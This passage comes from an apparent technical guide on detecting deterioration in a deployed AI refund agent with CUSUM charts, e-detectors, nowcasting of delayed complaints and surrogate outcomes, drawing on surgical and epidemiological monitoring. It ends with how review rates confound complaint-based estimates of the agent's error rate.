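For Poisson counts whose mean doubles from 2.5 to 5, the log-likelihood ratio simplifies to x_t × ln 2 − 2.5. A day with no complaints scores −2.5, and each complaint adds 0.69. The total goes up on days with four or more complaints and down on days with three or fewer. In the invented series below, the agent gets worse at the start of day 6, and the threshold is 6.9.

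| Day | Complaints | Score for the day | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | +0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 2 | −1.11 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | +1.66 | 1.66 |
| 7 | 4 | +0.27 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 7 | +2.35 | 4.28 |
| 9 | 3 | −0.42 | 3.86 |
| 10 | 5 | +0.97 | 4.83 |
| 11 | 6 | +1.66 | 6.49 |
| 12 | 5 | +0.97 | 7.45: alarm |

The alarm comes on the seventh day after the change, although no single day had more than seven complaints.

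### Choosing the threshold and predicting the delay

Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the average interval between false alarms is at least e^h. The shop can therefore set h = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to average at least 1,000 days between false alarms.

CUSUM also has the shortest possible worst-case delay of any rule with the same false-alarm interval. Gary Lorden proposed this measure in 1971, defining it as the average delay when the change comes at the worst moment and after the most misleading data. He proved that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest possible approaches one as the false-alarm interval grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the two are equal for any false-alarm interval. Both results assume that the observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known.

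The best rule depends on how delay is measured. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for every possible starting date of the change, instead of using only the most likely one. It is optimal for a change that comes long after monitoring begins, following many false alarms. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) found a significant difference between the two procedures only for small changes.

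CUSUM's delay is easy to estimate. After the change, the total rises each day by an average amount D, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easy it is to tell the new distribution from the old one. The total has to climb from about zero to h, so

detection delay ≈ h / D.

For the refund agent, D = 2.5 × (2 ln 2 − 1) = 0.97 per day, so the delay is 6.9 / 0.97, or about 7 days. The chart with a cutoff of 9 takes twice as long and gives false alarms more often.

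A smaller shop whose agent handles only 50 cases a day, with the same error and complaint rates, gets a confirmed complaint about every eight days. D is 20 times smaller, so the same rule takes about 143 days to detect a doubling, compared with a week at the larger shop. In both shops, about 60 more serious errors than usual reach customers before the alarm, because the rule needs evidence from about the same number of cases.

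The delay formula is a first-order approximation that is accurate only when the threshold is high, because it ignores how far the total overshoots the threshold and how often the total returns to zero. The guarantee is also conservative, because e^h is only a lower bound on the false-alarm interval. This hardly matters for the larger agent, but for the 50-case agent a threshold of about 3.5 would already give a false-alarm interval of roughly 1,000 days. A small organisation should therefore find its threshold by simulation instead of the formula, though the delay would still be about 57 days.

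### Harder cases and the surgical CUSUM

Complaints can also rise because the cases have become harder. Suppose 80% of the shop's cases are simple, with serious errors in 0.5% of them, and 20% are disputed claims, with serious errors in 3%. The overall error rate is 1%. If disputed claims grew to 60% of cases, the rate would rise to 2%. The CUSUM would probably raise an alarm within a week or two, even though the agent handles each type of case as well as before.

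Surgeons have the same problem, since those who take the sickest patients lose more of them. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted CUSUM to compare each outcome with the patient's own expected risk. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, a paper on how best to monitor surgical performance, give the scores. If p is the patient's expected probability of death and R is the increase in the odds that the chart should detect, then

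- a death scores ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)];
- a survival scores ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)].

R is often set to 2, which represents a doubling of the odds. The death of a patient with a 1% risk then adds 0.68 to the total, while the death of a patient with a 30% risk adds 0.43. Survival subtracts 0.01 for the low-risk patient and 0.26 for the high-risk one.

The shop could do the same by estimating the chance of a complaint for each type of case. In the daily version, it would replace the 2.5 in the score with the number of complaints it expects from that day's mix of cases. If 60% of the day's cases were disputed claims, it would expect about 5 complaints, so a day with five complaints would score −1.5 instead of +0.97.

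With this adjustment, the shop can tell only whether the agent has got worse at a given kind of case. When there are more disputed claims, twice as many errors reach customers, which is a good reason for more review whoever is to blame. The shop should therefore run both the adjusted and unadjusted versions. If only the unadjusted version raises an alarm, that would suggest the agent needs more checking because its work has become harder.

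The adjustment also makes the threshold depend on the mix of cases. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, tested more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart-surgery data and found that a change in patient mix almost doubled the number of false alarms in some of them. False alarms were more common when the average risk was lower.

### What surgeons' experience adds

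Hospitals have argued for years about which chart to use. A popular alternative to the CUSUM, the variable life-adjusted display (VLAD), plots the running difference between expected and observed deaths. Steiner and Woodall object that it has no floor at zero, so a surgeon can build up credit that delays detection of a later decline. They simulated 10,000 CUSUM charts for each of several situations and compared them with published VLAD results. When a surgeon with a normal 10% death rate lost six patients in a row, every CUSUM was over its limit at the 100th patient, right after the run, but only 32% of the VLADs were. When mortality was double the expected 1% from the start, the VLAD was more likely to be over its limit at 25 patients (8% against 1%), but the CUSUM was more likely to be from 75 patients onwards. Steiner helped invent the surgical CUSUM, but he and Woodall suggest displaying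 the VLAD, because it is easier to read, and running a CUSUM in the background to raise alarms.

Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, combined the two for the same reason. One surgeon in their data had 2.5 fewer major adverse events than expected over 14 months, but the CUSUM flagged two bad spells in that time, at operations 41–52 and 67–90. It also flagged three good spells in only 145 operations, so some of the signals may have been due to chance.

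Other methods sometimes outperform CUSUM. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated doctors' adherence to guidelines and found that an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent results the most weight, provided feedback significantly earlier than CUSUM and was much easier to interpret. This is compatible with Moustakides's theorem, which concerns the worst-case delay in detecting one specified change. A chart that is slightly slower in theory may be better in practice if the people who receive its alarms understand it.

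### What breaks the guarantees

How quickly a CUSUM detects a change depends on the size of the change. The shop designed its CUSUM to detect a doubling. If complaints rise by only 40%, from 2.5 to 3.5 a day, the average daily score is still slightly negative, at −0.07. The total no longer climbs steadily, so the alarm goes off only after a run of bad days. That would take roughly six weeks for the refund agent and two years for the 50-case agent. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on when AI agents can safely reuse stored reasoning, cites an earlier observation that a badly specified CUSUM can take longer to detect a real change than to raise a false alarm.

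The shop can run several CUSUMs, each designed for a different increase. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe two more systematic solutions. One estimates the most likely size of the change each time new data arrive, and the other averages the evidence over many possible sizes. In theory, when the time between false alarms is long, both detect a change nearly as fast as if its size were known. Both need more computation, because neither can generally work from a single running total.

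**Slow drift.** If errors grew by 5% a month, they would take about 14 months to double, and the average daily score would stay negative for the first seven months. Updating the baseline every month would make the drift even harder to detect, because each month's slightly higher complaint rate would become the new normal. The shop should keep comparing the agent's results with those from a fixed period when it carefully checked the agent's work.

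*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) examines a CUSUM system that has monitored deaths in English hospitals since 2007. In the year before an alert, the risk of death relative to expectation rose by about 5% a month on average. That may partly reflect slow deterioration, but an alert by definition follows an unusually bad run, so some rise would appear even if the underlying risk had not changed.

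**Dependent data.** A courier that loses a van full of returns can cause 20 complaints at once, which the CUSUM would count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. In the factory example, measurements taken close together in time were similar, and using standard charts would have meant stopping production unacceptably often. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that for users' interactions with language models, it may be more relevant to look for a change in the expected value of each observation given the earlier ones.

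The baseline can also be wrong. The shop gets only about 76 complaints in a month, so a normal rate estimated from one month could easily be off by 20%. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021), which studies a different type of chart, found that very early false alarms became more likely as the baseline was estimated from less data.

**Seasonal volume.** If the agent handles 2,000 cases a day after Christmas, complaints will double even if its error rate stays the same. The shop can correct for this by scaling the expected number of complaints to the number of cases. The type of case may change too, since gifts often come back without a receipt. The English system includes the season in its estimate of each patient's risk.

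**Many metrics at once.** If the shop runs ten independent detectors that each give a false alarm about every 1,000 days, it will get one about every 100 days. The English system monitors 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures in about 135 hospital trusts. Its designers set the chance of a false alarm at 0.1% a year for each combination, which allows up to 17 a year across the country. Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance alone may have triggered 49 of the 255 alerts in nearly three years. Others were important, and an early one helped start the investigation that exposed severe failings in emergency care at Stafford Hospital.

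To get back to one false alarm in about 1,000 days overall, the shop can raise each of its ten thresholds by ln 10, from 6.9 to 9.2. Detecting a doubling of complaints then takes between 9 and 10 days, up from about 7.

### E-detectors

Several of these problems come from having to know exactly how the data behave when nothing is wrong. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that this is impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI. Its methods build on *e-detectors*, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo introduced in *E-detectors* (2022).

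An e-detector can be explained as a series of bets. Each day a gambler receives one new dollar and bets that the agent has got worse, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if it hadn't. Let M be the gambler's total wealth, including what earlier dollars have won or lost. As long as nothing has changed, no strategy for when to stop can make the average wealth greater than the average number of dollars received:

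E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ], for every stopping rule τ.

This is the definition of an e-detector. Suppose the shop raises an alarm as soon as M is at least 1,000. By the inequality, the average time to a false alarm is then at least 1,000 days. The argument does not require the data to be Poisson or independent.

The shop still has to define what counts as normal. It might specify that the expected share of cases leading to a complaint is at most 0.25%, whatever has happened so far. If the Christmas rush brings harder cases and pushes the share above that limit, the detector may raise an alarm, which would be correct under the shop's definition. To handle changes of unknown size, Shin and colleagues average several e-detectors, since the average is also an e-detector. They tested the approach on eight seasons of the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results, assuming only a limit on the points difference,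 and it detected the team's improvement in the season when LeBron James returned.

### How an average can mislead

A long average time to a false alarm may still allow many early false alarms. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a rule that tosses a coin and raises the alarm on day 1 for heads and day 7 for tails. The average is four days, but half the time the false alarm comes on day 1. Moving the later alarm to day 1,999 would raise the average to 1,000 days, but the rule would be just as useless.

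E-detectors rule this out. With a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm by day t is at most t/b, so a threshold of 1,000 limits the chance to 3% over the first 30 days. The bound also holds for deadlines that depend on the data, with the average deadline in place of t. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any alarm rule satisfying the bound for all such deadlines is equivalent to an e-detector with threshold b. CUSUM also satisfies the bound when its assumptions hold, because its likelihood ratios are a special case of these bets.

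Even without such tricks, a detector with a long average time between false alarms can raise one early. When nothing changes, the time to a false alarm often follows a roughly exponential distribution. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) calculates that a detector that averages 180 measurements between false alarms has a 28% chance of raising one within the first 60. By the same reasoning, a detector that averages 1,000 days between false alarms has about a 31% chance of raising one in its first year.

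Ramdas describes a chart with a false-alarm interval of 100 observations that has a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first observation and is stricter afterwards. If the average shifts by one standard deviation at the start, the chart detects it on the first observation 39% of the time, compared with at most 9% for any e-detector with a threshold of 100. Its worst-case delay is slightly longer, at 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. A shop that has just switched to a new model might well accept the longer delay for a better chance of immediate detection, since a change is much more likely then than on an ordinary day.

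### No alarm is weak evidence of safety

A month without an alarm is weak evidence that the agent hasn't got worse, so it isn't a good reason to review less. Suppose the 50-case agent's error rate doubles on the first of the month, and the shop uses the threshold of 6.9. The shop should expect about 7.6 complaints in 30 days instead of 3.8, but reaching the threshold from zero by the end of the month would take 16. The chance of no alarm that month is above 98%, almost the same as if the agent hadn't changed. A manager who thought at the start that there was a 20% chance of a deterioration should still think so at the end. Even with the lower threshold of 3.5, the rule would miss most such deteriorations in the first month.

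Steiner and Woodall simulated mortality at double the expected 1%. At the 200th patient, only 32% of the CUSUMs were over the limit that signals an increase in deaths.

A low running total doesn't justify reducing review either. The total cannot fall below zero, so it looks the same after one quiet day as after an excellent year. This floor lets the detector catch a decline quickly, but it discards the evidence of good performance that the shop would need first.

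To collect that evidence, the shop needs a separate test in which it assumes the agent is unsafe unless there is enough data to conclude otherwise. Suppose the test should pass an agent with a 1% error rate 95% of the time, and one with a 2% error rate only 5% of the time. With complaints as the only data, the test would need about a week of the refund agent's cases, but about four months of the 50-case agent's. Reviewers' findings are therefore an important second source of data for the smaller shop.

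All of this depends on affected customers continuing to complain at the same rate. If a new version makes twice as many errors but its more pleasant refusals keep complaints from rising, as in the earlier example, a detector based only on the number of complaints cannot detect the increase in errors, however long it runs.

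## Allowing for outcomes that arrive late

A CUSUM would take about 7 days to detect a doubling of the refund agent's errors if the shop could confirm each complaint on the day of the decision, but confirmation takes 30 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and the arrival of its true outcome the *blind period*. Card fraud usually comes to light within days or weeks, when customers report charges they didn't make, while medical outcomes can take years.

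For the first 30 days after the agent gets worse, every complaint that the shop confirms is about an older case. Then the bad cases start to mature, and the CUSUM needs its usual 7 days of them. The alarm therefore comes after 37 days. The agent is making 10 more serious errors a day than before, and 84% of them get past review, so the number of additional errors that reach customers before the alarm is

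1,000 × 0.01 × 0.84 × 37 ≈ 310.

More generally,

extra harm = volume × rise in escaped-error rate × (lag + detection delay),

where the escaped-error rate is the share of cases in which a serious error reaches the user.

About 250 of the 310 errors come from the lag and only 60 from the detector, so even a perfect detector would not prevent most of the harm. The larger shop should therefore try to get its outcomes sooner. At the smaller shop, which handles 50 cases a day, the CUSUM needs 143 days of cases and the alarm comes after 173 days. The lag accounts for only 13 of its 73 extra errors, so that shop should look for more evidence.

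The larger shop may be causing part of the lag itself. Suppose customers complain promptly, and the shop investigates a random half of the complaints within five days of the decision. With half the data, the CUSUM needs about 14 days instead of 7, but the alarm comes after 19 days instead of 37. KV, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link*, studied a similar queue, in which a sensor's readings wait to cross an unreliable wireless connection. They found that sending the newest reading first shortened the detection delay. In a complaints department, that policy would further delay the customers who had already waited longest, so a random fast track seems fairer.

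### Why the latest cases look good

If the shop plots confirmed complaints by the date of the decision, the line falls towards the present because many complaints about recent cases haven't arrived yet. Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes German counts of COVID-19 hospitalisations, dated by positive test, that were too low at first and sometimes took weeks or months to become complete. In advertising, *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) uses the term "fake negatives" for customers who seem not to have bought anything but will buy later.

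The correction divides each count by the share of outcomes that should have arrived by that age. Suppose the shop takes at most 30 days to confirm a complaint, confirmations are spread evenly over that time, and the agent's error rate doubled 20 days ago. Each row below covers 10,000 cases, which would normally lead to about 25 confirmed complaints.

| Age of cases | Complaints confirmed so far | Share expected by that age | Estimated final number |
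|---|---|---|---|
| 31–40 days | 25 | all | 25 |
| 21–30 days | 21 | 5/6 | 25 |
| 11–20 days | 25 | 1/2 | 50 |
| 1–10 days | 8 | 1/6 | 48 |

The last column shows the doubling, but a manager looking only at the second column would see nothing wrong and might even think the agent had recently improved. The estimate for the newest cases is very rough, since a count of 8 is consistent with a final number anywhere from about 21 to 95. The row above is much more informative because its range, about 32 to 74, excludes the normal 25.

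Johnson and colleagues estimate the expected shares from past reports. They check how reliable the corrected figures are by repeating the correction as of earlier dates and comparing the results with what eventually came in. The shop could do both with its own complaint records.

Actuaries developed this kind of correction to estimate insurance claims for events that had happened but not yet been reported. According to *Nowcast-It*, a guide to the method for epidemiologists, researchers later applied it to HIV/AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19. Advertisers use their own version. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014), the outcome is a purchase, which can come up to a month after someone sees an advertisement. A second model predicts the delay, which helps determine whether someone who hasn't bought anything should count as a non-buyer or it is too early to tell. *Multi-Head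 Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that 58.7% of purchases in its data came on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period. Waiting 30 days for complete data would make the predictions badly out of date, but they would be badly biased if everyone who hadn't yet bought counted as a non-buyer.

The method assumes that the pattern of delays stays the same. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) warn in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* that in advertising this pattern differs between advertisers and can change over time. Suppose the refund shop hires more staff and now confirms every complaint within 15 days. It would then have confirmed a third of the complaints about the newest cases, instead of a sixth. An unchanged agent would have about 8 confirmed complaints in the bottom row instead of 4, as if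 its errors had doubled. When young cases trigger an alarm, the shop should first check whether it has started handling complaints faster.

Early outcomes may also be unrepresentative, as Solozobov points out. A customer whose refund went to the wrong card will probably notice quickly, but one who was wrongly told her warranty had expired may take weeks to find out. If a new version of the agent made more errors that customers notice late, the corrected figures would look fine until those complaints came in.

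### Charts that use partial follow-up

The surgical CUSUM that Steiner and colleagues introduced records whether each patient survived for a fixed period, such as 30 days, so it updates only after that period has passed. *The STRAND Chart* notes that a later version, which takes account of how long patients survive, has the same delay. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) credits Biswas and Kalbfleisch with a 2008 chart that follows survival in real time. It counts each failure as soon as it happens, and it counts the time each remaining patient has stayed well so far.

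This matters most where failures are slow. In Britain, an artificial hip should have less than a 5% chance of failing within ten years, and nobody would want to wait ten years to learn that a design was bad. Begun, Kulinskaya and MacGregor (2019), in *Risk-adjusted CUSUM control charts for shared frailty survival models*, used a score for each period of

O × ln R − (R − 1) × E.

O is the number of hip implants that failed in the period, and E is the number expected to fail, given how long each had been in use. R is the multiple of the expected failure rate that the chart should detect. If R is 2, the score is O × ln 2 − E. This is the same score used earlier for the refund agent, except that E now includes only the failures expected by this point.

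Begun and colleagues tested their chart on British records for two hip implants that the national registry had flagged for failing too often. For one of them, the chart raised an alarm four years before regulators became aware of the problem. The registry first flagged one of the two, the Biomet M2A-38 cup, in 2014, about three years after surgeons last used it. Because the researchers picked implants already known to be bad, the study is better evidence of the chart's speed than of its false alarm rate in routine use.

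Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, developed a version for Dutch hospitals that also estimates the size of the increase. It finds the starting point after which patients' results differ most from what was expected, and excludes everyone treated earlier. The refund shop could do the same. If confirmations are spread evenly over 30 days, the cases decided in the t days since the change would normally have led to 2.5 × t²/60 confirmed complaints. If the error rate doubles, the evidence after t days is about 0.97 × t²/60, which reaches the threshold of 6.9 after about 21 days. About 175 extra errors would reach customers before the alarm, instead of 310. If the shop confirmed every complaint on exactly the 30th day, this chart would have no advantage.

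After an alarm, the shop also needs to know when the trouble began so that it can reopen the right cases. *Change Point Estimation in Monitoring Survival Time* (Assareh and Mengersen, 2012) describes a way to estimate this for heart surgery. The estimates were better with longer follow-up, so the shop may want to increase review right after the alarm and decide a few weeks later how far back to look.

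### Changes that only outcomes reveal

Some data, such as the customers' requests and the agent's replies, arrives without delay. Solozobov tested how useful such data is for monitoring. He used about 590,000 online card transactions from six months, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and trained a simple fraud model on the first month. For the later months, three monitors tracked the transactions' features, the model's scores and its uncertainty, without data on which transactions were fraudulent.

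The combined monitor detected the change in all five later periods when Solozobov added noise to three of the features, and again when he changed both the features and the fraud labels. He then left the features alone and relabelled a growing share of the fraudulent transactions as legitimate, so that only the link between inputs and outcomes changed. The monitor did not detect this in any of the five periods.

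The last result was certain in advance, because a monitor without outcomes uses only the inputs and what the model does with them. If neither changes, the monitor is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had happened, however many of the decisions are now wrong. Better statistics cannot solve this, because the data are the same in both cases. The perfect score on changed inputs is also weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect subtler changes, since the added noise was large and Solozobov could compare each period with an undisturbed copy of itself.

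Solozobov separately simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days, using a score from 0 to 1 for how well the available evidence supports decisions. Without drift, the score fell below 0.5 after about 32 days. By day 60 it was 0.42 without drift and 0.24 when the link to outcomes had changed. These figures mostly reflect the decay rates and weights he chose, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it.

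For the refund agent, an invisible change could be as simple as a new returns policy. Suppose the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60 and forgets to update the agent. Customers' messages and the agent's replies look the same as before, but many of the late returns it refuses should now be accepted. A model update is a little easier to notice because the replies may change. Even then, a monitor that checks only replies can show that the agent is refusing more people, but not whether those extra refusals are correct.

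Outcomes help only if they arrive in time. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated a model that predicts whether technology workers will seek treatment for their mental health. Over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each, they weakened the link between how much a worker's condition interfered with work and whether the worker sought treatment. Among workers the model predicted would seek treatment, the share who did so fell from 78% to 69%. The monitors that didn't use outcomes gave no reliable alarm.

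A detector that did use outcomes fired at step 6 when they arrived instantly and at step 10 when they took a week. With a delay of a month or a year, which would be more realistic for this outcome, it did not fire within the simulation's roughly 34 days. A month's delay is 18 steps, so the detector would presumably have fired around step 24, or day 40, in a longer simulation. By then the model would have been at its worst for about a week.

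### Early signs as substitutes

The shop could also look for an early event that predicts the late outcome. Statisticians call such an event a *surrogate*. Suppose dissatisfied customers reopen 50 of the refund agent's 1,000 daily cases within two days. In the shop's old data, 1 in 25 reopened cases led to a confirmed complaint, compared with 1 in 1,900 of the others. The shop could then use this week's reopened cases to predict next month's complaints.

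For such predictions to show the effect of a change to the agent, two conditions have to hold. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets them out:

- *Surrogacy*, a condition that Ross Prentice proposed in 1989: once the surrogate is known, it makes no further difference to the late outcome whether a case had the old version or the new one. In practice, the surrogate has to carry the whole effect of the change.
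- *Comparability*: the relation between the surrogate and the late outcome is the same now as in the data from which the shop learned it.

Suppose a new version of the agent explains its refusals so persuasively that only 30 customers a day reopen their cases. The old relation predicts 1.7 complaints a day instead of 2.5. But if the new version also makes twice as many errors, and customers discover them only when their bank statements arrive, the true figure could be 5. Surrogacy would then fail, because the update affects complaints in a way that doesn't show up in reopened cases. Comparability could fail even if the agent stayed the same. For instance, if the shop started emailing everyone a "reopen my case" button, many people with no real grievance would reopen their cases.

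A surrogate can mislead even if the whole effect passes through it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that something unobserved may affect both the early sign and the late outcome. For example, assertive customers may be more likely both to reopen a case and to complain. Estimates from the old data would then overstate how much a fall in reopened cases reduces complaints.

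Companies that run many experiments still find early signs useful. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most of the experts thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

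The exceptions matter when setting a review rate because they often involve quality. Facebook once removed some quality controls from its ranking for a random group of users, mainly those against clickbait and ad-heavy pages. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less so. Many of the experts also doubted that the two conditions hold on their own platforms, and said early signs may predict later outcomes poorly when a product changes radically. Replacing the model behind an agent could well be such a change.

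The experts generally preferred to learn surrogates from experiments, by comparing the early and late effects of many past changes. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that this takes at least as many experiments as there are short-run measurements, and typically many more. A shop that updates its agent six times a year will not have enough. It can still treat a rise in reopened cases as a reason to check more cases, since a month of unnecessary checks wastes only staff time, but it shouldn't treat a fall as a reason to check fewer.

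### What the lag does to the loop

So far the lag has only delayed an alarm. If a rule also raises and lowers the review rate, the lag can make it change the rate in the wrong direction. Suppose the shop can correct complaints for the effect of review, so the rule uses the agent's exact error rate from a month ago. Every ten days, the rule cuts the review rate by five percentage points if that error rate was 1%, and raises it by five points if it was 2%. The agent gets worse on day 0, and somebody fixes it on day 40.

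| Days | Error rate now | Error rate the rule uses | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| 10–20 | 2% | 1% | 15% |
| 20–30 | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| 30–40 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 40–50 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 50–60 | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| 60–70 | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| 70–80 | 1% | 2% | 25% |

The review rate falls while the agent is performing badly and starts to rise on the day the agent recovers. Over the 80 days, reviewers check 12,000 cases and stop 136 serious errors. With a fixed rate of 15%, they would have checked the same number of cases and stopped 144. The difference is small, but the shop built the rule to do better than a fixed rate. If reviewers had checked all 12,000 cases during the 40 bad days, they would have stopped 192.

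A delayed rule can also cause swings when the agent doesn't change at all. Suppose the shop has a target for the number of errors that reach customers, and each day the rule adjusts review enough to close a fraction k of the gap between the actual number and the target. The rule sees the gap g as it was L days ago, so

dg/dt = −k × g(t − L).

Whether the amount of review settles or keeps swinging depends only on k × L. If k × L is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, the gap closes smoothly. Between 0.37 and π/2, or about 1.57, the rule overshoots and the swings gradually die out. Above 1.57, each swing is larger than the one before, until review reaches 0% or 100%. For a lag of 30 days, the rule can close at most about 1.2% of the gap per day without overshooting, and the swings start to grow at about 5.2%. At that point, a full swing takes four times the lag, or 120 days, which a manager could easily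 mistake for a seasonal pattern.

Both examples go wrong because the rule acts again before the results of its last action are in. In the table, the cuts on days 10, 20 and 30 all rest on cases from before the agent got worse. The shop should change the review rate no faster than outcomes mature. After a cut, the first affected cases take 30 days to mature, and the shop then needs at least another week of cases to judge them. That allows one cut about every 40 days, and at that pace the rule in the table would have made one mistaken cut instead of three. The test that the agent should pass before a cut is separate from the CUSUM. For the 50-case shop, that test needs about four months of cases if complaints are the only data. With the 30-day lag, that shop should wait about five months between cuts.

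The shop doesn't have to wait that long to increase review. If it does so because of incomplete complaint data or a jump in reopened cases, and the alarm turns out to be false, it has wasted some reviewers' time. It should then wait 40 days before cutting review again, or the rule will start reacting to its own corrections.

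## Separating the agent's performance from the effect of review

Complaints depend on both the agent and the people who check its work. The table shows what the refund shop would eventually confirm for one day's cases, with an 80% catch rate throughout.

| Agent's error rate | Review rate | Serious errors reaching customers | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 4 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 20% | 16.8 | 5.0 |
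| 1% | 100% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 20% | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 9.6 | 2.9 |

An agent with a 2% error rate produces 1.2 complaints a day when people review all of its cases, while an agent with a 1% error rate produces 2.5 a day when people review 20% of its cases. A manager who saw only the complaints would cut review of the first agent, even though it makes more errors. If its review also fell to 20%, its complaints would quadruple.

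Smaller cuts are harder to notice. Cutting review from 20% to 5% raises complaints from 2.52 to 2.88 a day, about 14%, with no change in the agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 11 months of complaints at each review rate. By then, the cut would have let nearly 400 more serious errors through, and the shop might well have concluded that the cut did no harm.

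Both problems come from a feedback loop in which the review rate affects the signal used to set it. Review also confounds comparisons between agents, because organisations tend to check the agents they trust least, and the checking improves those agents' results.

The shop could try to remove the effect of review by arithmetic. If s is the share of affected customers who complain, then

agent's error rate = complaints / (N × s × (1 − r × c)).

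At a 20% review rate, this method works even if the shop misjudges how many errors its reviewers catch. If they catch 60% instead of the assumed 80%, the estimate is off by less than 5%. Under full review, the same mistake makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two, because the few remaining complaints depend mostly on what the reviewers miss.

Reviewers may also work harder when the agent is worse. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how long to check each draft. Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. The total time is lowest when the reviewer lets errors through in 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of cases. Reaching that rate takes about 4 minutes of checking per case if the agent errs 2% of the time, and about 12 if it errs 10% of the time. Users would see the same 0.85% with either agent,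 so only the reviewers' hours would show which was worse. The model assumes that reviewers know the agent's error rate, which few do, but it shows that good review can completely hide from users how bad an agent is.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that predicts risk. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors see the prediction and can schedule a follow-up appointment. If these appointments keep many high-risk patients well, the model's correct warnings look like false alarms. Researchers call this effect of a model on the outcomes it predicts *performativity*.

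Feng and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of deterioration and compared several versions of the CUSUM. A naive version, which ignored the effect of treatment, was "highly erratic". It was the fastest to detect deterioration when risk rose for all patients, because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when doctors began acting on its warnings. In other situations it was one of the slowest.

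One remedy is to assign treatment partly at random, with known probabilities, and then divide each outcome by the probability of the treatment the patient received. This method, called *inverse-probability weighting*, removes the bias, but it didn't always speed up detection. When the deterioration affected patients without a follow-up appointment, randomising slowed detection because it left fewer of those patients to observe.

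Weighting also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of receiving each treatment, a condition called positivity. Feng and colleagues point out that violations are more likely when the model is more accurate, presumably because doctors have less reason to depart from its advice.

For the refund agent, review corresponds to the follow-up appointment. The shop already picks cases for review at random, so it can count complaints among the unreviewed cases. At a 20% review rate, 800 unreviewed cases lead to 2.4 complaints, or 3 per 1,000. At 5%, 950 unreviewed cases lead to 2.85 complaints, again 3 per 1,000. This rate changes only if the agent, the cases or customers' willingness to complain changes.

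When every case is reviewed, there are no unreviewed cases to count. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of work on performativity, describes hold-out groups, whose members receive standard care whatever the model predicts, but notes that these are difficult to set up in some medical settings. For the shop, a hold-out group would mean letting some cases through unchecked, which is hard to justify if it distrusts the agent enough to review everything.

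Random assignment can also show whether review reduces complaints at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If the two groups' outcome rates add up to a and differ by d, the number of cases needed in each group is about

3.84 × (2a − a²) / (2d²).

Unreviewed refund cases lead to complaints 0.3% of the time, and reviewed ones 0.06%. The shop needs about 2,400 cases of each kind, or 12 days of reviews, to test for this difference. A test of that size would still miss the effect about half the time, so the shop should double the number of cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl could not reliably detect a difference even with 10,000 cases in each group when the two rates were nearly equal.

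### Outcomes that exist for only some cases

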